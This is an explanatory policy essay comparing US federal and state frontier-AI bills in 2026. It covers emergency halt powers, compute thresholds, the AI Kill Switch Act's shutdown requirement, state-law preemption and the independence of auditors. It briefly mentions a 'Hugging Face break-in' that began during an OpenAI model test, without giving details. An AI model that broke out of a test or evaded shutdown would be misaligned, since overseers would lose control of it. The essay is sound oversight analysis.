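The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, and the secretary could use it before the standards were finished. This covers the most urgent danger in the meantime. But until the testing duties began, the secretary would have to rely on information from the press, intelligence agencies or companies that volunteered it. A model could be dangerous for months before officials knew enough to act.

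An emergency power also gives a president a way to punish a company. The Straits Times reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, four months before the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if a judge approved and there was an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

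Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary halt a model at once for, say, 14 days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. An expiry date makes more sense for a halt order than for a testing duty, because an unjustified halt is more dangerous to leave in force and the government would have to produce its evidence while the emergency was recent. The sponsors promise due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), where Jacobs also describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes". A scheduled, independent review would make the promise to adapt easier to test.

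### Quick starts, fixed limits and state laws

California could put its law into effect within about three months because developers, rather than officials, wrote the detailed requirements. The SAFE AI Act's longer wait would give officials time to write their own standards, which should be more demanding, but it would also expose the act to the kind of lobbying that led to delays in Europe. Congress could start incident reporting and evaluator access within a few months, and the evaluators' early findings would help officials write better standards.

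The July FRONTIER Act used the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and later substantial modifications (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Yearly revision would stop such a threshold from going out of date, but each revision would also give developers a chance to ask for a higher one. A law could reduce this risk by letting officials bring more models under the rules quickly but requiring a legislative vote to exempt any. Because this would deliberately favor coverage, the law would also need a separate way for a small developer to show that its model was harmless.

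The AI Kill Switch Act shows that a limit can also be wrong from the start. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, are offered to others and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have covered the break-in that inspired it, which began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Romano expects this sort of mistake from lawmakers who act in a hurry.

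These designs also conflict over state laws. A single national rule is cheaper to follow, but it also leaves opponents with only one law to attack. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. One reaction posted by Capitol Releases asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise there could be a period with neither in force. The SAFE AI Act avoids that gap by keeping stronger state laws, so California's and New York's reporting duties would continue during its 18-month wait.

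The June predecessor would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, but the override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. This is unusual, because most arguments about sunset clauses assume that the safety rule is what expires. If Congress had done nothing, states would have regained their powers. That is a better use of expiry, although three years is a long time for a state to wait if the federal rules prove weak.

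Dropping the override may have made the FRONTIER Act harder to pass. Obernolte has not formally sponsored the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. But keeping the override would have drawn opposition from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, says he would reject a federal standard that prevented states from going further.

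### Objections to the laws and bills

Developers' most practical complaint is that they may have to follow several similar laws at once. The state laws differ on reporting deadlines and audits, and other states could add requirements. For now, the similarities matter more, because New York and Illinois drew on California's approach and a developer can reuse much of the same framework in all three states. A state could reduce the remaining extra work by accepting a report written for another state, provided it met the stricter deadline.

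Large developers may still prefer one federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a plan that a frontier developer published in June. Under it, Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then block states from regulating separately. Companies that support this plan would benefit from a common rule but have little reason to preserve the state laws. A federal law copied from the state laws would be a gain if it were well enforced, but it would also move enforcement from three attorneys general to one administration.

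AEI's report opposes the stricter federal bills for a different reason. It argues that required transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The European standards support this view, since they arrived too late for the original timetable. But a developer can disclose a dangerous practice and continue it, and SB 53 does little to stop that. Transparency is a good first step if legislators have a way to act on what they learn. The federal power to block a model would give them one.

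Trump's objection goes further. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he resists anything that might hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. He prefers to let companies police themselves, as in the White House accord. Requiring approval before release would have drawbacks, since a useful model might sit unused while officials tested it.

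Schiff replies in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that companies that put safety first risk falling behind, so voluntary limits are hard to sustain. A law covering every American developer would remove much of that disadvantage against domestic competitors. It would not bind Chinese competitors, and Schiff concedes that the problem is global. His argument is therefore stronger for duties that take a few days or weeks, such as a well-staffed test, than for a long pause.

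People also disagree about who should do the checking. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that models are becoming harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. Her organisation promotes mandatory audits, but her point doesn't depend on that. An outside auditor may still become too close to the developers that pay it. The July FRONTIER Act would have had the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the industry. The SAFE AI Act would instead use government evaluators, who have less reason to please developers. However, they can lose their funding or their orders to test when the administration changes.

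Using both government evaluators and auditors would cost more, but each group could catch the other's failures. Government evaluators could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, and auditors could continue if an administration withdrew its own staff. If the law kept the auditors' duty in force without the commerce secretary's approval, a future secretary could not stop outside testing just by reassigning a few dozen officials.
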